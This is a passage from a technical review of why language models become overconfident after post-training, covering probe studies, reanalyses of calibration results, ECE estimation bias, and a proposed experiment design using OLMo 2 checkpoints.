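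Xi and colleagues tested whether an overconfident reasoning model contains better information than it states. Using 10,000 graded TriviaQA questions, they trained a linear probe to predict whether Qwen3-14B's answer would be right, based on the model's hidden state after its reasoning and just before its answer. They then split the Brier scores for the probe and for the model's stated confidence into reliability and resolution, which each cell lists in that order.

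| Question set | Stated confidence | Probe | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.052, 0.059 | 0.001, 0.116 | 0.197 |
| EntityQuestions | 0.297, 0.040 | 0.000, 0.098 | 0.196 |
| Natural Questions | 0.207, 0.023 | 0.009, 0.077 | 0.246 |
| SimpleQA-Verified | 0.480, 0.001 | 0.019, 0.004 | 0.061 |

On TriviaQA, the model's stated confidence was on the wrong scale and had only half the probe's resolution. An increasing function can correct only the scale. Fitting the best such function (isotonic regression) lowered the Brier score from 0.184 to 0.128, still above the probe's 0.081. The model therefore contained information that no such rescaling of its stated confidence could recover.

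By contrast, the probe had almost no resolution on SimpleQA-Verified, where the model was right only 6.6% of the time. Its Brier score was 0.076, worse than the 0.061 it would have got by assigning every answer a confidence of 6.6%. Its AUROC was 0.704, so it could still partly rank correct answers above incorrect ones. On such obscure facts, missing knowledge may limit confidence more than misreporting does.

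Xi and colleagues then trained the model to state the probe's estimates, a method they call probe-guided self-distillation. The original model answered each TriviaQA training question 20 times, and the probe scored every response. They replaced the model's stated confidence with the probe's score, discarded responses whose wording contradicted the new number, and fine-tuned on 10,000 of the rest. In most runs they fine-tuned the base version of Qwen3-14B, but in one they started from the reasoning model itself. The table gives the ECE and then the AUROC of the stated confidence.

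| Method | TriviaQA | Average of the other three sets |
|---|---|---|
| Original reasoning model | 0.178, 0.825 | 0.542, 0.715 |
| Isotonic regression fitted on TriviaQA | 0.013, 0.825 | 0.274, 0.714 |
| Probe scores, starting from the reasoning model | 0.031, 0.926 | 0.135, 0.774 |
| Probe scores, starting from the base model | 0.024, 0.928 | 0.113, 0.783 |
| Success rates, starting from the base model | 0.093, 0.878 | 0.227, 0.747 |

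The third row is the most relevant to whether the information survived, because training started from the same weights that had produced the overconfident estimates. ECE fell to 0.031 on TriviaQA, and the rise in AUROC shows that the model did more than lower all its confidence estimates. The estimates also improved on question sets outside the training data.

An ablation on the base model confirmed that the improvement came from the probe's scores. With the same loss, ECE on TriviaQA was 0.159 when the examples contained the original stated confidences and 0.033 when they contained the probe's scores. Success rates, the share of the 20 attempts that were right, worked less well as targets, although they estimated the model's accuracy more closely. Xi and colleagues suggest that the probe's scores were easier to learn because they depended on information already in the hidden state.

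A probe can detect information that the model doesn't use. Kumaran and colleagues could decode whether an answer was correct even from positions where changing the activations had no effect on stated confidence. Training a model on a probe's scores may therefore create a new link between the hidden state and stated confidence, rather than restore one that earlier training had broken.

The information is also limited. When Xi and colleagues compared several answers to the same question, the probe's AUROC was only 0.650. The probe mainly separated questions the model could answer from those it couldn't. Some of that ability could come from general knowledge of which questions are hard, though Kadavath and colleagues found that models were somewhat better at predicting their own success than that of another model with similar ability. The probe also missed stable misconceptions. On multiple-choice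 questions where the model chose the same wrong answer however the options were ordered, the probe's average confidence was still 0.67.

### Evidence that training destroys information

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, argue that some training does remove information about errors. They compared reasoning models with the models they were built from, and trained probes to predict whether each model would answer TriviaQA questions correctly. Probe accuracy fell after training with only reinforcement learning or only SFT, but rose after training with both:

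| Reasoning model | Training | Probe accuracy before and after | Question accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMath-Zero | reinforcement learning | 54.5%, 34.4% | 54.5%, 34.4% |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | reinforcement learning | 53.9%, 15.5% | 45.4%, 15.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | SFT | 63.2%, 47.2% | 63.2%, 47.2% |
| GLM-Z1-32B | both | 68.1%, 70.8% | 68.1%, 70.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | both | 61.1%, 65.1% | 61.1%, 65.1% |

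The table provides no evidence that the models lost knowledge of their errors. In nine of ten cases, the reported probe accuracy equals the share of questions the model answered correctly. A probe that always predicted "right" would produce the same pattern without containing any information. For MiMo after training, a probe that always predicted "wrong" would have been 84.5% accurate, so the reported 15.5% cannot measure how much information was available.

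Yao and colleagues also measured sampled-answer confidence. ECE rose by 0.042 for DeepMath-Zero and by 0.073 for Qwen3-14B, which they classify as trained by SFT alone. It fell by 0.026 for GLM-Z1-32B. These changes could come entirely from reliability. Xi and colleagues' probe had an AUROC of 0.948 on TriviaQA in Qwen3-14B, so the model still had a great deal of information about its errors, whatever its training did to calibration.

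Other comparisons also count against a general loss. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found that post-trained Qwen3 models had higher AUROC than their base versions, whether it measured confidence from token probabilities, stated numbers or hedges. The post-trained models also had lower ECE, which conflicts with the results of Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues for the same family, but AUROC is the relevant measure here. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that the direction in activation space that separates true from false statements was similar in base and post-trained models. This evidence is indirect because recognizing a false statement is a different task from predicting one's own errors.

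A better test would follow a probe through training. The closest example concerns memory for facts in the prompt. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tracked an Olmo 3 7B model through 2,400 steps of GRPO on programming problems. The model's accuracy at recalling the facts fell from 59% to 51%, but a probe refitted at each stage showed no trend. We would expect this if the information survived but the model became worse at using it. However, the paper notes that failing to detect a trend does not prove the information stayed constant.

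## How to design an experiment that separates the explanations

In most comparisons so far, researchers changed several suspected causes at once, or changed one cause in a model that was already overconfident. A small laboratory could use public models and training code to avoid both problems. It would start from one family of base models, change one suspected cause at a time, and then combine the most important changes.

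OLMo 2, an open model family from the research institute AI2, suits this purpose because it comes in sizes from 1 to 32 billion parameters and its training data are public. The laboratory could do all the training runs below on the 1-billion-parameter model.

| Run | Starts from | Training | Compare with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | base model | varied questions with unhedged answers | base model |
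| Familiar SFT | base model | only questions the base model already gets right | ordinary SFT |
| Hedged SFT | base model | the ordinary questions, with hedges that match how often the base model is right | ordinary SFT |
| Longer SFT | ordinary SFT | a second set of questions | ordinary SFT |
| DPO | ordinary SFT | right and wrong answers to the second set | longer SFT |
| PPO | ordinary SFT | second set, ordinary reward model | longer SFT |
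| Calibrated PPO | ordinary SFT | second set, calibrated reward model | PPO |
| GRPO | ordinary SFT | second set, reward of 1 or 0 | longer SFT |
| Probability GRPO | ordinary SFT | stating the chance that a given answer is right, with a Brier-score reward | unnormalized GRPO |
| Unnormalized GRPO | ordinary SFT | the same, without dividing by the standard deviation | probability GRPO |

With three random seeds per condition, this makes 30 runs. Repeating five conditions (ordinary SFT, longer SFT, GRPO and the two PPO conditions) at 7 and 13 billion parameters adds another 30. Longer SFT is an essential control because any difference between SFT and PPO could otherwise come from the extra training. Both PPO conditions need some prompts that ask the model to state its confidence as a number, as in the experiment by Leng and colleagues, so that the reward models can score those numbers.

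Varying the prompt requires no training. Every model, including the base model, answers the same test questions with and without a chat template and with and without lettered options, which gives four combinations.

Models of different sizes differ in both capacity and knowledge, so comparing them doesn't separate the two. One way to vary knowledge alone is to follow Hager and colleagues, who trained models to do worse on 11,679 easy science questions, with a penalty to limit how far the weights drifted. But this training acts directly on the answer probabilities that the experiment has to measure. It would be cleaner to add invented biographies at the end of pretraining, some once and others 10 or 100 times, and test whether overconfidence is worse on the rarer facts.

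### What each explanation predicts

For each explanation, the table gives the predicted change in calibration error if that explanation were the only cause. Bold marks the predictions that differ from the others in the row.

| Change | Pretraining loss | Size or knowledge | Instruction tuning | Data selection | Rewards | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model, or more exposure to the tested facts | same | **lower** | same | same | same | same |
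| Ordinary SFT instead of no SFT | same | same | **higher** | same | same | same |
| Familiar instead of ordinary examples | same | same | same | **higher** | same | same |
| Hedged instead of unhedged examples | same | same | **lower** | **lower** | same | same |
| DPO, PPO or GRPO instead of longer SFT | **higher** | same | same | same | **higher** | same |
| Calibrated instead of ordinary reward model | same | same | same | same | **lower** | same |
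| No normalization in probability GRPO | same | same | same | same | **lower** | same |
| Chat template added to the base model | same | same | same | same | same | **higher** |
| Chat template removed from a post-trained model | same | same | same | same | same | **lower** |
| Free-text answers instead of lettered options | same | same | same | same | same | **lower** |

Two pairs of explanations make the same prediction in one row and different predictions in another. The loss and reward explanations both predict that PPO does more harm than longer SFT. But only the reward explanation predicts that a calibrated reward model would help. Under the loss explanation it should not, because PPO still doesn't minimize cross-entropy. Rewarding stated confidence by its Brier score would be a poor way to separate the two, because the Brier score is itself a proper loss, so both explanations predict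 an improvement. The instruction-tuning and data-selection explanations both predict that hedged examples help, but they differ on whether ordinary SFT does harm.

The normalization row is under rewards because dividing by the standard deviation changes what training effectively rewards. This distortion occurs only when all the responses in a group judge the same answer, so the table of runs specifies a given answer.

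The laboratory also has to decide in advance which kind of confidence should change. Unhedged examples should mainly affect hedges and stated confidence, and right-or-wrong rewards should sharpen the distribution of sampled answers. Most entries in the table are "same", and failing to find a difference doesn't confirm them. A workable rule is to count two ECEs as the same only if the whole confidence interval for their difference lies between −0.02 and 0.02. About 10,000 test questions should make the interval narrow enough, not counting variation between seeds.

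### Why some changes have to be combined

Changing one factor at a time can't reveal whether the effect of one depends on another. The answer-token results of Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues for Llama 3.1 8B illustrate the problem, because one of the four possible conditions is missing:

| ECE on MMLU | Plain prompt | Chat template |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.066 | not reported |
| Post-trained model | 0.118 | 0.167 |

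The template adds 0.049 to the post-trained model's ECE. If x is the missing value, the interaction between post-training and the template is

(0.167 − 0.118) − (x − 0.066)

If x were 0.070, the template would add only 0.004 to the base model's ECE. The interaction would be 0.045, so nearly all the template's effect would depend on post-training. If x were 0.115, the template would add 0.049 to both models' ECE and the interaction would be zero, so the effects of the template and post-training would add. A value above 0.115 would mean that the template raises the base model's ECE more than the post-trained model's.

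The missing value also determines how much of the total increase, 0.101, belongs to each cause. Adding post-training first and the template second attributes 49% of the increase to the template. If x is 0.070, adding the template first attributes only 4% to it. Neither percentage is more correct, so the laboratory should report all four values and the interaction instead of dividing the total.

A base model may never have seen the special tokens in a chat template, so a high ECE with that template could reflect the unfamiliar tokens more than the conversational format. A third format that labels the turns "User" and "Assistant" in ordinary text would help separate these possibilities. The instruction should also stay the same in every format, unlike in the published comparison.

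Mean confidence minus accuracy is a better quantity than ECE for calculating the interaction, with ECE reported beside it. Changes in ECE aren't simply additive, because ECE takes absolute values and because accuracy differs between the conditions (62.8% for the base model and about 69% for the other two).

### Controls

| Control | How its absence shows |
|---|---|
| Equal accuracy, by reweighting or by using a matched set of questions | ECE falls by about as much as accuracy rises, while mean confidence hardly moves |
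| Equal data and training steps | the difference between methods shrinks when they get the same answers or the same number of steps |
| All four kinds of confidence | one kind gets worse while another stays the same or improves |
| Test tasks absent from tuning | calibration is good on the tuned tasks and poor on new ones |
| Several seeds | runs that differ only in their seed vary as much as the methods do |
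| Bootstrap intervals | the better method changes when the test uses a different sample of questions |

Accuracy can change a lot between training stages. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) reports that Tülu 3.1 8B answered 65.9% of GSM8K problems correctly after SFT and 82.2% after DPO. That gain alone could lower an overconfident model's ECE by 0.16. The gain on MMLU, from 60.4% to 63.8%, would distort the comparison much less.

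Giving each training method the same data is difficult. Li and colleagues trained their three models on the same mathematics problems, but the SFT model learned from a stronger model's solutions while the GRPO model learned from its own attempts. *Know When You're Wrong* reduced this difference by having the model write its own solutions for SFT and keeping the correct ones. GSM8K accuracy rose from 92.5% to 94.6% with those solutions, but fell to 83.1% with the dataset's solutions. However, keeping only correct solutions removes the questions that the model can't answer, so the training resembles SFT on familiar questions. The laboratory should therefore drop the same questions from every run.

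One measure is not enough, even for one kind of confidence. In the mathematics study by Wang and colleagues, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards improved the ECE and Brier score of stated confidence, but its AUROC fell. Tracking only ECE would have missed this loss. Splitting the Brier score into its parts, as in the previous section, would help locate it.

Different measures of confidence can also move in opposite directions. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) found that SFT tended to make confidence from token probabilities too high and confidence from agreement between samples too low. The way a single measure is calculated can also change the result. In *Know When You're Wrong*, dividing each answer's probability by the total for all permitted answers raised the AUROC of Gemma 3 4B on yes-or-no questions from 0.457 to 0.788. The laboratory should settle such details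 before it sees any results.

*Confident in a Confidence Score* also shows why runs should be repeated. It compared 216 combinations of model, task and confidence measure before and after SFT, using three seeds. Confidence became worse at ranking answers by quality in 112 combinations and better in 104, but only 43 of the declines and 47 of the improvements were statistically significant. When the comparison started from the end of the first epoch instead of the untuned model, 110 combinations got worse, but only two of those declines were significant. Many apparent effects of longer training could therefore be noise, although three seeds give little power to detect real effects.

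Bootstrap intervals measure a different source of noise, the choice of test questions. Researchers draw a new set of questions at random from the test set, allowing repeats, and recalculate the difference between two models on the new set. They do this 1,000 times and take the middle 95% of the differences as the interval. Each draw must use the same questions for both models and keep all the sampled answers to a question together.

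### Sampling bias in ECE

Even a perfectly calibrated model usually has a measured ECE above zero. If it gives 20 answers a confidence of 0.75, the expected number of right answers is 15, but it may well get 13 or 17 right. ECE averages the absolute gaps across bins, so these chance errors don't cancel.

For a calibrated model with an equal number of answers in each bin and an accuracy close to a in all of them, the expected ECE is roughly

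0.8 × √(a(1 − a) × number of bins ÷ number of answers)

The factor 0.8 converts a standard deviation into an average absolute deviation. With a at 0.75, the ECE that arises from chance alone is:

| Test answers | 5 bins | 10 bins | 20 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| 2,000 | 0.017 | 0.024 | 0.035 |
| 20,000 | 0.005 | 0.008 | 0.011 |

Using fewer bins reduces this bias but can hide real errors, because overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin cancel out. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) shows that the number of bins that best balances the two problems grows with the cube root of the number of answers. With eight times as many answers, the best number of bins doubles, and the theoretical upper bound on the bias only halves.

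*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) measured the bias by simulating image classifiers with known true calibration. Bins with equal numbers of answers gave less biased results than bins of equal width. Detecting a calibration error of 2% took more than 10,000 samples, and with fewer than 500, only errors above 10% were detectable. These figures are for a squared version of ECE and one simulated set of confidences, so they are only a guide for language models.

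A laboratory can run a similar simulation on its own results. It keeps the model's confidences, randomly marks each answer right with a probability equal to its confidence and wrong otherwise, and calculates the ECE. Repeating this many times gives the range of ECEs that a perfectly calibrated model would produce on those questions.

This bias may substantially inflate the published Llama figures. Of the 18 MMLU accuracies Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report for their six models, 15 match a whole number of right answers out of 285, so they probably tested most of the models on only 285 questions, five from each of the 57 subjects. With that few questions, a calibrated model whose top-answer confidences were spread evenly from 0.25 to 1 would have an ECE of about 0.055, or roughly half that if the calculation covered all four options. The base model's ECE of 0.066 could therefore be mostly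 due to chance. The bias is largest for well-calibrated models, so post-training probably harms calibration more than the published ECEs suggest.

With 285 questions, the standard error of each ECE would be about 0.025, so a missing value of 0.070 would be hard to distinguish from 0.115. Using MMLU's full test set of about 14,000 questions would reduce the standard error to about 0.004.

Ordinary bootstrap intervals don't correct for bias. Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2024) found in *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error* that these intervals contain the true value too rarely, especially when the calibration error is small. If every resampled ECE is positive, the interval excludes zero even when the model is perfectly calibrated. Intervals for the difference between two models are less affected, but can still be misleading when one model is close to calibrated.

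Sun and colleagues correct the bias in the squared version of ECE. Suppose a bin contains two answers, each with a confidence of 0.5 and a 50% chance of being right. Each answer's deviation from its confidence is +0.5 if it is right and −0.5 if it is wrong. The uncorrected estimate squares the average deviation, which gives 0.25 when both answers are right or both are wrong and zero otherwise. Its expected value is therefore 0.125 even though the model is calibrated. The corrected estimate multiplies the two deviations together, which gives 0.25 when the outcomes match and −0.25 when they differ, so its expected value is zero. With more answers, the method averages the products of all pairs of distinct answers in each bin. Sun and colleagues also derive a confidence interval for this estimate.

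*V-ECE* (2026) avoids bins by fitting a model that predicts correctness from confidence. For ordinary ECE, the fitted model only has to identify which confidences are too high and which are too low, so errors in how far off they are don't make the estimate worse. The laboratory could report this estimate beside the binned one. If the two estimates differ on which training run is better calibrated, the result depends on the estimator and is too unreliable to use.

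### Dose-response tests

If a suspected cause is real, increasing it should usually increase the effect. Testing it at several levels also makes the result harder to attribute to something else than a single comparison would, because an alternative cause would have to rise and fall with those levels.

For reward training, the natural dose is the penalty weight β. In the earlier example, where an answer starts with a probability of 0.6 and a reward advantage of 1, the formula for the RLHF optimum gives these final probabilities:

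| β | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final probability | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.99 |

If sharpening causes the overconfidence, confidence in sampled answers should follow a curve of this shape while accuracy rises more slowly. Each run has to continue until confidence stops changing. As a check, multiplying the reward by a constant should produce the same final confidence as dividing β by that constant, because both changes have the same effect on the optimum.

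For SFT, the dose could be the share of familiar examples (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%) or the number of epochs. The number of epochs is harder to interpret because it affects both how much the model learns and how much it overfits. The laboratory should therefore record the held-out loss after each epoch. If calibration gets worse while that loss is still falling, overfitting is an unlikely cause.

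Measuring a model only before and after training could miss much of the change in between. *Confident in a Confidence Score* followed models for ten epochs and scored how well confidence ranked their outputs, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one. The score fell by as much as 0.290 between consecutive epochs, and the best-performing confidence measure could also change from epoch to epoch. In a dose-response test with only two or three doses, such a swing in the score could look like a trend.

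### Reversal tests

A reversal test removes the suspected cause to see whether the effect disappears. If the suspected cause is the prompt template, the laboratory can easily remove it and ask the same model again. To test a cause introduced during training, the laboratory has to return to the checkpoint before it was introduced and train again without it.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), which introduced the RLCR reward for stated confidence, includes two training runs that differ only in the reward. Both started from OLMo 2 7B Instruct and used HotpotQA questions.

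| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 16.4% | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 61.7% | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| RLCR | 61.3% | 0.09 | 0.58 |

The two trained models are almost equally accurate, so accuracy cannot explain the difference in ECE. But mean confidence (accuracy plus ECE) was already about 0.95 before this training, so the swap, like Ma and colleagues' rerun of RLCR, has the weakness of starting from an overconfident model. Starting from the protocol's ordinary SFT model would support a stronger conclusion about the cause, if that model was calibrated.

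Only retraining the model without the suspected factor can identify what caused its overconfidence. Repairs such as the further fine-tuning by Xiao and colleagues are not reversal tests, because they could work whatever the cause was.

If a model stays overconfident after the laboratory removes a reward partway through training, the reward may still have caused the overconfidence. The new training may contain nothing that pushes the model's confidence down. Restarting from a checkpoint saved before the laboratory added the reward, and training without it, avoids this problem.

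### What open checkpoints allow without new training

AI2 has released checkpoints from each stage of OLMo and Tülu post-training, so before training any models, a lab can measure at which stage miscalibration appears. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes OLMo 2's stages as SFT on a mixture with 939,104 prompts, then DPO, then RLVR. Measuring all four kinds of confidence at each stage, with both prompt formats, would also fill the missing cell for these models.

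Tan and colleagues found signs of harm to calibration after SFT in Olmo 2, and *The Alignment Paradox* found them in Tülu 3, but both measured only token probabilities. Xia and colleagues studied stated confidence at each training stage but did not measure ECE. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the developers' report on OLMo 3.

*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) shows the value of such a series, although it studied how models evaluate sources rather than calibration. It tested OLMo 3 after SFT, after DPO and after two versions of RLVR, with about 7,680 trials at each stage. The model's ability to distinguish coherent descriptions of a method from incoherent ones was 0.44 after SFT, 0.39 after DPO, and 0.53 and 0.61 after the two versions of RLVR. Comparing only the first and last stages would have missed the fall after DPO. The model's ability to detect made-up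 statistics was close to zero at every stage, so neither DPO nor RLVR can have caused that weakness.

The training stages are only natural experiments, because each one changes the data along with the method, and the order is always the same. Comparisons between sizes have a similar problem. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models were trained on the same SFT mixture, but the 1- and 32-billion models were trained on a slightly modified version. According to Xia and colleagues, the 7- and 13-billion models also had different preference data, and their RLVR data came from GSM8K and from a separate set of mathematics problems. Size is therefore the main difference between the 7- and 13-billion models only up to the end of SFT, and GSM8K is a poor test of the 7-billion model's final calibration.

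Once the checkpoints show at which stage confidence and accuracy diverge, the laboratory can concentrate its own training on that stage. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) shows that this is feasible. It trained a treated OLMo 2 model and a control through SFT, DPO and two stages of RLVR with AI2's public code, keeping almost all the original settings in the RLVR stages. Most of the RLVR work ran on 40 GB A100 GPUs, which are now several years old. Repeating a single stage with one change, such as a different reward or cross-entropy training on the same questions, would take much less compute than the full set of 60 runs and could rule out some explanations first.
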